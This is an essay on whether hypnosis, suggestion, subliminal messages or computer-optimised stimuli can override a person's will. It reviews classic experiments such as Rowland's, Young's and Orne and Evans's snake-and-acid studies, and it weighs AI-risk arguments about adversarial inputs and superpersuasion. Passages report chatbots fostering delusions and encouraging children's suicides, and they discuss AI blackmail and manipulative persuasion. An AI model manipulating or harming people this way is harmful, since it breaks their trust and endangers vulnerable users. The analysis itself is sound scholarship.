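# Can Any Input Override a Human Will? The Evidence from Hypnosis, Suggestibility and Subliminal Messages

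## What hypnosis, suggestion and subliminal messages are, and what overriding a will would mean

Can any words, sounds or images reliably make people act against their will? In *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis*, the American psychiatrist Martin Orne (1962) considered a version of this question, whether a deeply hypnotised person will commit antisocial or self-destructive acts. He called it one of the oldest questions in the hypnosis literature and judged it still unresolved. People later suspected that subliminal messages, which cannot be consciously seen or heard, might also override the will, and some writers now extend that suspicion to AI systems. Hypnosis and subliminal messages are the natural place to start because researchers have tested them in experiments for decades.

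Hypnosis is a procedure in which one person gives another suggestions, usually after an opening routine called an induction. A suggestion is a statement that something is happening or will happen, such as "your arm is rising". The hypnotist wants the listener to experience the arm rising, not just to raise it. *Definitions of hypnosis and hypnotizability and their relation to suggestion and suggestibility* (Kirsch, Cardeña and colleagues, 2011) describes such suggestions as calling for a change in experience without any change in the outside world.

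Many specialists use the word "hypnosis" for a mental state instead. Division 30 of the American Psychological Association, its society for hypnosis, adopted an official definition in 2014 that begins "a state of consciousness involving focused attention". Researchers still dispute whether any special state exists, and Sanger and Pietras (2026), in *Phenomenological-control framing of suggestion-based interventions*, avoid the dispute by using the word for the procedure and its setting. This usage is also more practical, because an observer can tell whether a hypnotist has gone through a procedure, whereas Kirsch and colleagues knew of no reliable marker for the state.

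### An ordinary session

The psychologist Gary Elkins (2013), in *Elkins Hypnotizability Scale (EHS)*, gives the full script of a session for measuring hypnotic suggestibility, meaning how many standard suggestions a person responds to after an induction. Gélébart, Fouré and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding hypnotic consciousness*, ran a comparable session in Lyon while recording participants' brain activity.

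Before hypnosis begins, subjects know roughly what will happen and have agreed to go along with it. The Lyon team provided consent forms for an initial screening and for the experiment. Elkins's hypnotist begins by telling the subject that this is a test of how they respond to hypnosis, that people respond differently, and that they don't have to try to do anything.

The induction comes next. In Elkins's version, the subject stares at a spot on the ceiling, holds a breath, lets the eyes close while breathing out, and relaxes from head to foot as the hypnotist counts down from ten to one. The Lyon participants held out an arm and stared at the thumb until the arm sank and their eyelids closed, then listened to a count that began at twenty. Their induction took a little over three minutes on average. Inductions vary a great deal. The one in *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered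 Colors* was a single word. Relaxation isn't required either, since hypnotists can induce hypnosis during strenuous exercise, according to *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* (Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer, 2024).

The easier suggestions concern simple movements. A hypnotist might ask someone to hold up both hands and imagine a force drawing them together. Elkins has the subject imagine four or five balloons pulling on a ribbon around the left wrist. After the session, the hypnotist asks whether the arm felt lighter and whether it floated up by itself. An arm that rose without any feeling of lightness scores zero, so raising it just to be obliging doesn't count. Psychologists call the feeling that a response happens by itself involuntariness. Whether the response is actually outside the person's control is a separate question.

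In harder suggestions, the hypnotist says that the subject's fingers have locked together, or that an arm has become as stiff as an iron bar, and then challenges the subject to pull the fingers apart or bend the arm. In Lyon, participants got ten tries at bending the arm, each lasting about four seconds. Elkins uses an arm too heavy to lift. The subject hears that they "cannot lift" the arm and then, oddly, that "you just don't want to lift it, in fact". Only being unable to lift the arm would mean that the subject had lost control of it, but the arm stays on the chair in both cases.

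Other suggestions are meant to change perception or memory. Elkins's subject walks through an imagined garden, smells a rose, and later opens their eyes to look for a small blue block on an empty table. Hypnotists can also suggest that a real object or a pain has gone. Elkins's last suggestion is for amnesia. The hypnotist tells the subject that a wall will stand between them and their memory of the session until the hypnotist says "Now you can recall everything."

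The hypnotist ends by counting from one to ten in a rising voice and checking that the subject feels alert. The Lyon hypnotist also had participants move their fingers, their hand and the arm that had been rigid, then talked with them about the experience.

### Delayed suggestions and hidden messages

A posthypnotic suggestion is given during hypnosis for the person to carry out afterwards, often on a cue. In *A Preconscious Neural Mechanism of Hypnotically Altered Colors*, the experimenters told two participants under hypnosis that they would see certain shapes in a certain colour, such as squares in red, once they were fully awake. They also told the participants to forget this suggestion. The experimenters then ended the hypnosis, ran the trials, hypnotised the participants again and cancelled the suggestion. A cue can also switch an effect on and off. The script in *Effect of hypnotic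 suggestion on cognition and craving in smokers* used one hand clap as the cue to see printed words as meaningless symbols, and two claps as the cue to read normally again. The plot of *The Manchurian Candidate* combines a delayed cue with amnesia. Orne (1970), in *Hypnosis*, an article for a US Navy research journal, cited it as the popular image of the technique, in which an agent carries out a foreign power's wishes without knowing it.

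A subliminal message is too brief or too faint for people to perceive consciously. Researchers usually create one in the laboratory by masking. They flash a picture or word for as little as one frame of an ordinary screen, about 17 milliseconds, and immediately cover it with a noise image for 100 to 150 milliseconds, as *A Re-Exploration of our Unconscious* explains. The hidden item commonly lasts no more than 50 milliseconds, the limit used in *The Right Inferior Frontal Gyrus Plays an Important Role*. Researchers then look for priming, an effect of the earlier stimulus on how the person processes or acts on a later one. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, they flashed a word such as "physicist" between two strings of random capitals just before a question about a man called John. Researchers also need to check that nobody saw the word, and one way is to make people guess.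 Participants in *Subliminal Semantic Processing of Grasping Actions* guessed right 50.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Hypnosis and subliminal messages would have to override the will in different ways. A hypnotised person hears every word and could in principle object to any of it. A viewer who never notices a message cannot object to it, but a message brief enough to go unnoticed cannot carry much of an instruction.

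### What would count as overriding a will

An input overrides someone's will if it makes them, by itself, do something they would refuse on reflection. If they acted because of force, a threat, a bribe, false information or a setting that made the act seem safe, that is a different kind of influence. Most of what people call mind control is one of these more familiar kinds.

Suppose someone watches a documentary about slaughterhouses, changes their beliefs and gives up meat. A month earlier they would have refused to. This is persuasion, because they could see the film and judge it, and they stand by the result. It would still be persuasion if every viewer gave up meat.

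An office worker who spends Friday afternoon on a report that nobody will read, because their manager asked for it, is obeying. They may resent the task, but they accept that managers get to set tasks, and on reflection they would rather do it than argue.

Deception gives a person false beliefs but leaves their will intact. Someone who buys a used car with a wound-back odometer wants the car they think they are buying, and would walk away if they knew the real mileage. Coercion changes a person's options without misleading them about the facts. A shopkeeper who empties the till for a man with a knife has made a sensible choice between two bad outcomes.

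To override a person's will, words or images would have to make them do something they object to when they know the facts and face no threat.

Suppose a hypnotist made someone see a loaded gun as a toy, and the person pulled the trigger. By the definition above, this is deception, because the person acted on false information. It would be far beyond what an ordinary liar could do, and people would be right to worry about it. But it differs from making someone fire a gun they know is loaded, and evidence that hypnosis can do one is not evidence that it can do the other.

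Any claimed override then has to pass a test with four parts:

1. The act is one the person would refuse. Letting an arm float up for a hypnotist doesn't qualify. Nor would a hidden advertisement that got thirsty people to buy a drink, since they had no objection to buying one.
2. The person believes that the act and its consequences are real.
3. The input causes the act. Showing this takes a control group that gets identical treatment apart from the input.
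4. The input works on most people, and not only on a chosen few.

The second part is especially hard to meet in a laboratory, because an ethical experimenter makes sure that nobody gets hurt and a sensible participant can guess this. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) complained that the best-known earlier experiments on hypnosis and dangerous acts had made only informal attempts to show that the subjects saw the danger, or that the requests went beyond what people will do for any experimenter.

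The fourth part matters because hypnosis researchers usually select their participants. Gélébart and colleagues screened 40 people and admitted only those who responded to at least six of twelve standard suggestions, including one with a challenge. That is reasonable for studying how responses work, but it leaves out the people on whom the method fails. Peter (2024), in *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine. A brief overview*, writes that only highly hypnotisable people can show the more difficult phenomena, such as paralysis and hallucinations. An input that overrode the will of one person in fifty would be alarming, particularly if someone could identify that person in advance, but it would not show that human minds in general have this weakness.

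### Why a fair control group is hard to build

The third part of the test looks like routine experimental practice. Kirsch and colleagues quote the field's long-standing rule that researchers may attribute a behaviour to hypnosis only if they already know that people are unlikely to show it in the normal waking state. But even fully awake people are not in a very normal state during an experiment.

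Orne (1962) reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that when an experimenter asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, they tended to ask "Why?" Others who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically responded to the same request with "Where?"

Orne wanted to find out whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter has. That required a task that unhypnotised people would refuse or soon give up. In one attempt, subjects were given a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away the subject's watch, said "Continue to work; I will return eventually", and gave up waiting after five and a half hours. In a harsher version, a card told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. They tended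 to keep going for hours. When asked later, they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal pilot studies with three or four people in each group, so they cannot establish how common such patience is. They do show why the comparison is difficult, because if people will do nearly anything that looks reasonable for a scientist, hypnosis can add very little to their compliance.

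Orne explained this by saying that most participants want to be good subjects and help the study succeed, so they look for signs of what the experimenter hopes to find. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants can work out what is expected of them, including campus rumours, the look of the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself.

Hypnosis is full of such cues. Orne noticed that hypnotists gave suggestions to hypnotised people with enthusiasm and conviction, then gave the same suggestions to the same people awake in a matter-of-fact voice, so anyone could work out when they were supposed to do well. Blinding the hypnotist is difficult, because a person who has just performed an induction knows it. The more recent paper *Can hypnosis displace the threshold for visual consciousness?* has the same problem. The group without an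 induction heard a suggestion as close as possible to the one for the hypnotised group, but the same man delivered both and knew which group was which.

Participants also bring expectations to hypnosis, and Orne showed how easily a hypnotist can create one by accident. His team made up a symptom of hypnosis, a rigidity that affects only the dominant hand. Students in one class watched a demonstration in which three classmates, prepared in advance, showed the symptom, and the lecturer remarked in passing that it was typical. A matched class saw the same demonstration without the symptom. A month later, volunteers from both classes were hypnotized in the laboratory. Most of those from the first class developed a rigid dominant hand without any suggestion from the hypnotist, and none from the second class did. Two hypnotists with opposite theories could each find evidence for their own theory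 in this way.

Asking people afterwards what they had guessed about an experiment may not reveal what they knew. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, describe an experiment in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted to knowing it at the end. They also warn against equating demand characteristics with faking. A person who picks up what the experimenter expects may pretend to have the experience, or may actually come to have it.

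Orne's own remedy was to compare hypnotised people with simulators, who do not respond to hypnosis and have instructions to fake it. The hypnotist doesn't know who is faking, and so has no reason to speak to the two groups differently. Orne acknowledged that if simulators behave just like hypnotised people, this shows only that the cues alone could have produced the behaviour. The hypnotised people may still have behaved that way for a different reason.

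## The case that the right input could override anyone, and the case that none can

The dispute is older than the word "hypnosis". In 1784 a French commission investigated animal magnetism, the healing practice from which hypnosis developed, and concluded that it must be dangerous to morality. In 1856 the Roman Inquisition warned all bishops that some magnetised people were "completely under the magnetizer's control". By then James Braid, the surgeon who introduced the term "hypnotism", had concluded that hypnotised people can still refuse a suggestion, and that hypnosis may even strengthen their moral sense. Orne reports all three of these early verdicts.

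By the 1880s, a French school supported each view. At Nancy, Hippolyte Bernheim thought a hypnotised person was an automaton who would comply with any suggestion, though he later moderated this view. At the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, Jean-Martin Charcot and his colleagues saw even deeply hypnotised people refuse suggestions they found disagreeable. In *Hypnotism and crime* (1890), Charcot recalled a subject of the Marquis de Puységur, who had discovered the sleep-like trance by chance a century earlier. The subject warned that he would have a crisis if anyone forced him to carry out a suggestion he did not accept.

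### The hypnotists' case for override

The psychologist W. R. Wells put the override view most bluntly in papers from 1940 and 1941, where he held that a hypnotised subject has to carry out whatever the hypnotist suggests. He attributed any refusal to shallow hypnosis or poor technique (summarised in Orne, 1972, *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*).

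A person who refuses a suggestion may not have been hypnotised deeply enough. When a patient flinches at the scalpel, the surgeon likewise concludes that the patient needs more ether, not that ether doesn't work. If hypnosis also comes in depths, experiments on lightly hypnotised people are weak evidence about the deepest stage. But an anaesthetist can measure the dose without waiting for the flinch. If refusal is itself the sign of shallow hypnosis, no result can count against the theory. Orne made this criticism of both sides.

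G. H. Estabrooks, a psychology professor at Colgate University, mostly came round to Wells's view. In *Hypnotism*, an article for *Scientific American*, Estabrooks (1936) wrote that a hypnotised person will do nothing against their moral code and "has a will of his own". He said that a subject given a rubber knife and told to commit murder will perform convincingly, knowing that it is a joke, but will refuse outright or wake up if given a really immoral suggestion. Yet the same article describes posthypnotic suggestions as compulsive. A subject told to take a certain chair on a signal would insist on having it, by force if someone else was sitting there. Estabrooks had won several bets against subjects who thought they could resist.

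Estabrooks wrote in his 1943 book on hypnotism that the conscious mind of a deeply hypnotised person "has been dethroned" and that the person's actions are "under the will of the operator", within limits he left for later in the book. His case is attractive because the control seemed to grow gradually. About half of subjects could not open their eyes when the hypnotist first dared them to, and after a dozen or so attempts this rose to about ninety per cent. With some people, the hypnotist could then stiffen an arm, fix them to their chair, set their hands turning round each other and finally have them stroke a cat that wasn't there. If practice gets most people past the first step, perhaps they could reach the later ones with better practice.

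Estabrooks himself gives reasons to doubt this. He thought only one person in five could reach the deepest stage, and attributed the difference to personality traits that psychologists did not know and could not influence. He also noticed that subjects who failed a challenge often hadn't tried. When he questioned them afterwards, they were certain they could have moved, but they had been comfortable and couldn't be bothered.

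A hypnotist might have a great deal of control over someone without overriding their will. Orne described several ways hypnosis might increase control. Hypnotised people might stop judging their own actions critically, and so pull a trigger without understanding the consequences. They might respond sensibly to a situation that isn't real, as when a hypnotist convinces a banker that he is ruined and can save his family only by shooting himself. They might give in because they and the hypnotist both believe that resistance is impossible. Or the hypnotist's command might compel them to act, whatever they wished and understood. Only this last kind of control would clearly override the will, and Orne knew of no definitive evidence for it.

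### Brain states, adversarial inputs and evolved flaws

Recent writers on AI risk have argued that the right input could override anyone because brains are physical. They reason that if your body can perform an act, some state of your brain would produce it. Anyone who could put your brain into that state could make you swing an axe whether or not you agreed, just as you blink without choosing to when something flies towards your face. Researchers can already bring about some brain states from outside. In rats, they have triggered and suppressed seizures by activating particular neurons.

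Artificial neural networks offer a more specific reason for worry. An adversarial example is an input that looks harmless to a person but makes a network produce an output the attacker chose. An attacker who has the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate how each tiny change to the input affects the output and combine thousands of changes that shift it in the desired direction. Brains are also networks of neurons, so perhaps some sequence of words or sounds would do the same to a person. The sequence wouldn't have to resemble an argument or a command, which makes the idea much stranger than anything Wells had in mind. It also means that the difficulty of convincing people doesn't refute the idea.

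Proponents use evolution to explain why a brain would have such weaknesses. Natural selection keeps whatever works well enough, and the human brain now operates in surroundings very different from those that shaped it. Proponents conclude that it must contain exploitable flaws, just as a large, untidy program has security holes that nobody has found yet. They think the psychologists of the last century studied too few people too briefly to have found many of these flaws. A company with hundreds of millions of users can try many variations of a message and keep the ones that work, without understanding why they work.

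If these arguments are sound, the failures of past hypnotists are only weak evidence that no input can override a person's will. A hypnotist works by voice, with a few scripts and a few hours, and the limits that hypnotists ran into may apply only to human persuaders.

### A brain state can exist and still be out of reach

Sceptics can accept that some brain states would produce the act and still deny that any input could put a person into one. An override requires words, sounds or images that can move the person's brain from its current state to one of those states in the time available. The brain-state argument shows that such states exist, but it doesn't follow that any input can bring them about.

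The rat experiments relied on more than sensory input. To control the neurons, researchers first had to insert proteins that made them sensitive to light, and then shine light directly on the exposed brain. Flashing lights can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy, so an image alone can sometimes push a brain into a state its owner doesn't want. But a seizure is a breakdown of coordinated brain activity, which a person needs to walk across a room and pick up an axe.

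Even if *A* and *R* overlap, somebody has to find the right input. Brains may be like the weather, where a small error in measuring today's state ruins next week's forecast. Simulating a brain accurately may take more computing power than anybody will have. Conversation also reveals very little about the brain behind it. Two computers can show identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack written for one will generally fail on the other.

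These difficulties weaken the comparison with adversarial examples most of all. Someone attacking an artificial network has its weights and can test a million inputs on a network that is exactly the same each time. Nobody has the equivalent of the weights for a living person. Nobody can reset the person after a failed attempt either, and the person remembers the attempt and can leave.

The brain certainly has evolved flaws. Visual illusions work on nearly everyone, including people who know how they are done. But seeing two equal lines as unequal doesn't make anyone do anything. Software engineers draw a similar distinction between a bug that crashes a program and one that lets an attacker take control of it. Evolution makes it likely that the brain has flaws, but not that any of them would let an outsider control a person.

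None of these objections rules out override, but they mean that supporters of the idea need to produce an input that works, or at least show a trend towards one, because the existence of the brain state is not enough.

### Ten words and a willing subject

The economist Bryan Caplan took the opposing view in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin had just granted that a machine could manipulate people only so much, however intelligent it was, though he thought nobody knew exactly where the limits lay. Caplan replied that no intelligence in the universe could come up with "10 words that will make me kill myself". He added, "Words don't work that way", and Wiblin agreed.

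Caplan gave no further argument, and ten words is very few. Earlier in the same interview he had said that a psychologically normal person can hardly listen to a very biased news source for long without starting to absorb its views, and he called the long-run effect "some kind of brainwashing". So he does think messages can change people a good deal if they hear enough of them. His remark rules out a magic phrase, but it leaves open what a persuader could do with ten thousand words, or with a conversation every evening for a year.

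He did argue, in discussing weapons, that most projects need several ingredients that cannot replace one another. Perfect blueprints for a nuclear bomb, for example, are little use to someone who cannot get the materials. Persuasion may be similar, with intelligence as only one of the ingredients. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and an AI that can only talk is also at a large disadvantage.

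Sceptics also cite hypnosis itself, the technique that was supposed to override people. Orne states that nobody can hypnotise people against their wishes or without their awareness, and that a stranger certainly can't. The psychiatrist Milton Erickson, who practised hypnosis for decades, argued that anyone who carries out a forbidden act under hypnosis already wished to do it. If they are right, hypnosis doesn't work on a person who refuses to cooperate.

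Hypnosis may not require explicit consent. Estabrooks thought that a skilled hypnotist could generally turn a sleepwalker's sleep into deep hypnosis without the person's knowledge or consent. The CIA's *Hypnosis in Interrogation* describes a psychotherapy patient who slipped into a trance while watching her own therapist demonstrate hypnosis on television, which embarrassed her in front of friends. But she already trusted the hypnotist and felt safe, and the article adds that people with negative attitudes to hypnosis are not susceptible to such trances. The sceptic's claim that hypnosis requires willingness therefore holds if "willing" means well disposed to the hypnotist, but not if it means having agreed to a session.

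The argument from willingness also doesn't apply to adversarial inputs, which would not need a person's cooperation. It may still be a good reason to think that hypnosis cannot override an unwilling person.

### "Cognitive security" is a weaker claim

In 2026 several writers warned that AI threatens people's control over their own minds, a warning that could easily be mistaken for a claim that the right input could override anyone. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt defines cognitive security as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions" in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026). A reader replied that even this definition assumes too much, because people only ever have influence over their beliefs, not control, and they share that influence with peers, mentors and advertisers.

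Most of Steinhardt's examples involve deception, coercion or persuasion, which are familiar kinds of influence. Scammers used live deepfake video to pose as the chief financial officer and other staff of Arup, an engineering firm, and got an employee who thought the instructions were real to wire 25.6 million dollars in 15 transactions. Steinhardt also expects AI to become very effective at blackmail, and he notes that leading language models are already about as persuasive as humans on political issues.

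His hardest cases to classify are people, some with no history of mental illness, who developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and children who took their own lives after chatbots encouraged them to. Caplan's ten words are a poor guide to how much harm a conversation can do. But these are individual case reports with no comparison group, and they don't establish that a chatbot made someone do what they would otherwise have steadily refused.

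Steinhardt expects more and more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, "in the worst case, everyone". He is talking about how many people AI could harm in some way, whereas Wells was talking about how completely a hypnotist could control one person. Steinhardt could therefore be right even if no one ever overrides another person's will.

In a 2026 opinion piece for the newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Sam Klein, a co-founder of the organisation Public AI, call the human brain a complex system "full of vulnerabilities" and say that people are already being "hacked". Their examples are clickbait, manipulative web design, fraud, and companies that test messages on huge numbers of users. They compare this to cracking a password by trying every combination, and they expect new AI systems to predict which messages will work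 on whom, and when. That would be a serious problem, but none of their examples overrides a person's will. Fraud deceives people, and clickbait gets their attention. Ginis and Klein also point out that GPT-4, an older language model, changed more minds in debates than human opponents did, and that conversations with such models have led people away from conspiracy theories, but both are cases of persuasion. Chatbots that tell people what they want to hear may do harm too, but their users can read and judge every word.

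They also acknowledge where the comparison with software fails. Software has an intended function, so we can say when somebody has subverted it. Because human thought has none, it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. They add that people whose beliefs have shifted typically construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the shift at all.

This last point makes an override hard to detect. If an input changed a person's values as well as their behaviour, they might approve on reflection of an act they would have rejected the day before. A researcher would have to find out what people would refuse before exposing them to the input, and people don't always predict this well.

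### How strong could persuasion become?

There are many degrees of influence between a good salesman's and total control. In 2026 a sceptic on an online forum described a scale of how persuasive an AI might become if all it could do was communicate, and gave reasons to doubt that it would reach each level.

| Level | What the persuader could do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Convince you of some things, such as a well-supported idea it is explaining, but less well than a good salesman | Little, since the sceptic thinks AI is already here |
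| Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something from you | People often persuade by offering money, status or company, which an AI may not have |
| Charismatic leader | Get people to devote their lives to a new cause | Such leaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill |
| Charismatic leader, personalised or at scale | Do this to a great many people, with a message fitted to each | Fitting the message to more than about a hundred types of person may add little |
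| Truly hypnotic | Make you do some things you would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis seems to need a suggestible person in the right setting |
| Arbitrary control | Make you do anything your body is capable of, perhaps by playing a noise | Nobody may be able to predict or reach the right brain state |

The sceptic would be surprised if AI became more persuasive than a personalised or mass-produced charismatic leader, and very surprised if it could control people arbitrarily. Even charismatic leaders' influence seems more limited when examined closely. Rasputin had enormous influence over the last Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, but largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. Others at court saw his influence, were not charmed by him, and murdered him.

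Override belongs at the top of this scale. Arbitrary control would include it, but a "truly hypnotic" persuader might or might not achieve it, because people for all sorts of reasons do things they would never normally do, and often stand by them. One can consistently think that AI could produce a thousand successful cult leaders, which would be a disaster, and that it could not override anyone.

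Some of the disagreement is over the meaning of "superpersuasion", roughly persuasion far stronger than the best human persuaders achieve. One participant in an online discussion had dismissed the idea for a year and a half, thinking it meant ordinary talk that somehow leaves the listener agreeing. A friend then explained that blackmail, bribery, deception, hypnotism and drugs all counted. The participant accepted this but complained that the word misleads anyone outside the technical community.

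A believer in superpersuasion replied that they did mean ordinary talk. They argued that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already get astonishing agreement by talking. Each fails with most people, but most people are susceptible to someone, so a machine that could imitate whichever persuader suits its listener would be more persuasive than any human.

The broad definition makes superpersuasion easy to believe in, because a large enough bribe would move almost anybody, but we learn little about minds from that, and a drug isn't even a message. The narrow definition raises the more interesting question. The believer's argument for it is good but limited, because people who are susceptible to someone about one thing may not be susceptible about everything. A cult leader's followers are the people who found that leader's offer attractive, and the same leader might have failed to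 persuade them to sell their children. The believer objected that sceptics keep demanding the power to persuade anyone of anything, which superpersuasion doesn't require, but overriding a person's will does require something close to that power.

### What each side should expect from the experiments

If Wells was right, deeply hypnotised people should knowingly do real harm, while people who are only faking hypnosis should refuse. Deeply hypnotised people should also be unable to resist a suggestion even when they have a good reason to resist, such as money. As technique improves, steadily fewer people should fail to respond. Outside the laboratory, there should be crimes in which a hypnotist took control of someone who barely knew them and had no other reason to obey.

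If Charcot and Erickson are right, people faking hypnosis should go as far as people who are hypnotised, or both groups should stop at the same point. People who sincerely want to resist should generally manage it. Each person's suggestibility should stay much the same, whatever the hypnotist tries. Where a crime does involve hypnosis, something else should explain the victim's compliance, such as a long and intense relationship.

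Subliminal messages test the idea that an input works better when people cannot object to it. If the brain has the flaws that proponents describe, a hidden message should be able to push people into choices they would otherwise reject. Sceptics should expect small, brief effects, mostly on people who already wanted something similar.

The argument from adversarial inputs is much harder to test with old experiments. Its supporters would expect human hypnotists to fail, because they had no means of searching for the right input. Evidence that hypnosis is weak would therefore count heavily against Wells but hardly at all against the people who now worry about machines. Their view could be tested with stimuli optimised by a computer. If they are right, these stimuli should move people much further than anything a human designed, and the advantage should keep growing as the computer gets more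 data about its target. Sceptics should expect the advantage to level off while people can still refuse.

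## Laboratory attempts to make hypnotised people do harm

Hypnotists began staging crimes in the nineteenth century. The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel handed a hypnotised man a piece of chalk, told him it was a knife and that there was a beggar in the room, and ordered him to stab the beggar in the stomach. The man did so without hesitating. Jules Liégeois, of the Nancy school, gave a hypnotised person a gun loaded with blanks and ordered them to shoot someone, and the person obeyed. *Hypnosis as a means of committing a crime* (Wójcik, 2025) cites both demonstrations as confirmation that people commit crimes under hypnotic suggestion.

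But chalk can't hurt anyone, and the man may have known he was holding chalk. The French psychologist Pierre Janet described a deeply hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière who stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar before an audience of judges and magistrates. After the visitors left, the students told her that she was alone and would now undress. She woke up at once. Orne, who retells the story, concludes that at some level she knew the crimes were pretend but that undressing would really embarrass her.

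By the 1930s, Erickson, Wells and others were telling hypnotised people to commit small offences with real objects, such as stealing a dollar bill, picking up someone else's wallet or tearing up notes that were supposed to be important. Wells's subjects complied with direct commands. Many of Erickson's refused, and some refused things that they later agreed to do when awake. Erickson concluded that hypnotised people keep "a full capacity and ability for self protection", in a passage that Murray (1965) quotes at length in *Hypnosis and Criminal Behavior*. But while Wells expected his subjects to obey, Erickson had told his that he took no responsibility for what they did and had made it clear that he wouldn't mind if they refused, which comes close to asking them to refuse.

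Real theft is also hard to stage in a laboratory. Orne points out that experimenters often pay their subjects, so when a reputable scientist tells a subject to take somebody's money, the subject will assume that the scientist will pay it back.

Some people may also want to do what the hypnotist suggests. Orne once watched a counsellor at a boys' camp tell a hypnotised kitchen worker to interrupt the camp director's Sunday service the next day and announce that the director's moustache looked atrocious and had to go. The worker did so confidently. Orne thought he must have enjoyed having an excuse to speak that way to a pompous man. If so, the act fails the first part of the test for an override, because the worker had no real objection to it.

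The same doubt applies to an experiment that John Watkins, an officer and psychologist, carried out in the US military in the 1940s. Watkins told a hypnotised soldier that the officer in front of him was Japanese and told him to attack. The soldier did, and several people had to hold him back. Even if he meant to do harm, he was deceived, because he acted on a false belief. In another of Watkins's experiments, a member of the Women's Army Corps gave away information that her superior, who was in the room, had ordered her to keep secret.

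### Rattlesnakes and acid

In 1939, L. W. Rowland of the University of Tulsa wanted to test acts that nobody could mistake for a prank. He put a large, active diamondback rattlesnake in a box with a window, told two deeply hypnotised people that it was a coil of rope, and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it at once and hit a pane of invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Rowland then repeated the test with two more people without telling them that the snake was rope, and both tried to grasp it. He also asked two hypnotised people to throw concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant's face, and both did so after being warned that it was very dangerous.

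For comparison, Rowland invited forty-two people of all ages to the laboratory to pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box.

P. C. Young repeated the experiment with eight deeply hypnotised people in a study published in 1952. Seven of them would handle snakes and throw nitric acid, although they recoiled from both when awake. Young also found that it made little difference whether he disguised the danger or simply gave the order. Someone who reaches for a rattlesnake on command looks much more like a person whose will has failed than someone who has been tricked into thinking the snake is a rope. Taken alone, the laboratory evidence up to 1952 seemed to support the claim that hypnosis can override the will.

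The weakness of these experiments is their comparison groups. Rowland pressed the hypnotised people hard but did not press the forty-two visitors in the same way. Young likewise put less pressure on his subjects when they were awake. Orne used a classroom demonstration to show how much such pressure can matter. At the start of a lecture he would tell one student to take off his jacket, another to swap neckties with his neighbour and a third to remove his shoes, and no student ever refused. Then he would ask the class what they would have thought if those students had been hypnotised.

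### The Sydney experiment

In the winter of 1960 Orne and Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney, working from an unpublished manuscript and letters from Young. After at least two hour-long sessions with each student, they selected six who responded very strongly to hypnosis. These students could go rigid, hallucinate, carry out posthypnotic suggestions and forget the whole session on request. Another six, who had shown no response in at least two attempts to hypnotise them, served as simulators and had to fool the hypnotist. Each simulator had watched one good hypnotic subject, but Evans gave them no coaching and did not tell them that anything dangerous was coming.

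Evans recruited the participants and knew which group each one was in. Orne ran the sessions without knowing this, so all twelve got the same commands and the same pressure if they hesitated.

Each student, whether hypnotised or pretending to be, went through the hypnotic induction in one room and then walked with closed eyes into another, where a large wooden box stood on a table. Two hidden lamps inside the box gave the only light. The experimenters could silently slide a sheet of plate glass across the box's window along felt-lined grooves. The student could not see whether the glass was there, and several members of the psychology department bruised their knuckles checking for it. Only one participant spotted the glass, on a day when the experimenters had forgotten to clean it.

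Orne told the student that they would feel an irresistible urge to do whatever he said. He began with harmless requests. The student took a coin out of the box and dropped it into a bag, then did the same with a piece of chalk, a gecko, and then a harmless green tree snake about 14 inches long.

Next an assistant wearing thick X-ray gloves put in a red-bellied black snake of the same length, a species whose bite can kill a person if left untreated. Orne stressed the danger and told the student to pick the snake up by the middle. The glass was now down, so a student who obeyed hit the glass firmly with their hand.

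Orne poured real fuming concentrated nitric acid into a small dish and let the student watch it eat away at a halfpenny for about a minute. Then he told the student to take the coin out with a bare hand. As precautions, the student was to do this as quickly as possible and then plunge hand and coin into a basin of lukewarm soapy water.

While Orne washed the student's hand and blocked the view, someone swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. The experimenters then took out the partition at the back of the box, revealing Evans sitting behind it. Orne told the student that they were furious with Evans for getting them into this, and ordered them to throw the acid in his face.

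Five of the six hypnotised students completed every task. The sixth was so upset by the gecko that the experimenters stopped. These results matched Young's, but all six simulators also completed every task.

Orne and Evans also tested people who were awake and not pretending to be hypnotised. The table lists every group and the attitude the experimenter tried to convey. Each group had six people, except the retest group, which had five, and the university staff, whose number is unspecified.

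| Group | What the experimenter seemed to expect | What they attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | Obedience | Five did all three dangerous tasks; one stopped at the gecko |
| Simulators | Obedience | Six did all three |
| Awake, told they were a control group for a hypnosis study | Obedience | Five did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
| Awake, treated like Rowland's visitors | Refusal | Three reached for the snake; one took the coin and threw the acid |
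| Awake, with no harmless tasks first | Unclear, because the experimenters had misunderstood each other | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid; a third took the coin |
| The five obedient hypnotised students, awake the next day | Refusal | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid; another took the coin |
| University staff, asked informally | Refusal | All refused, even the coin |

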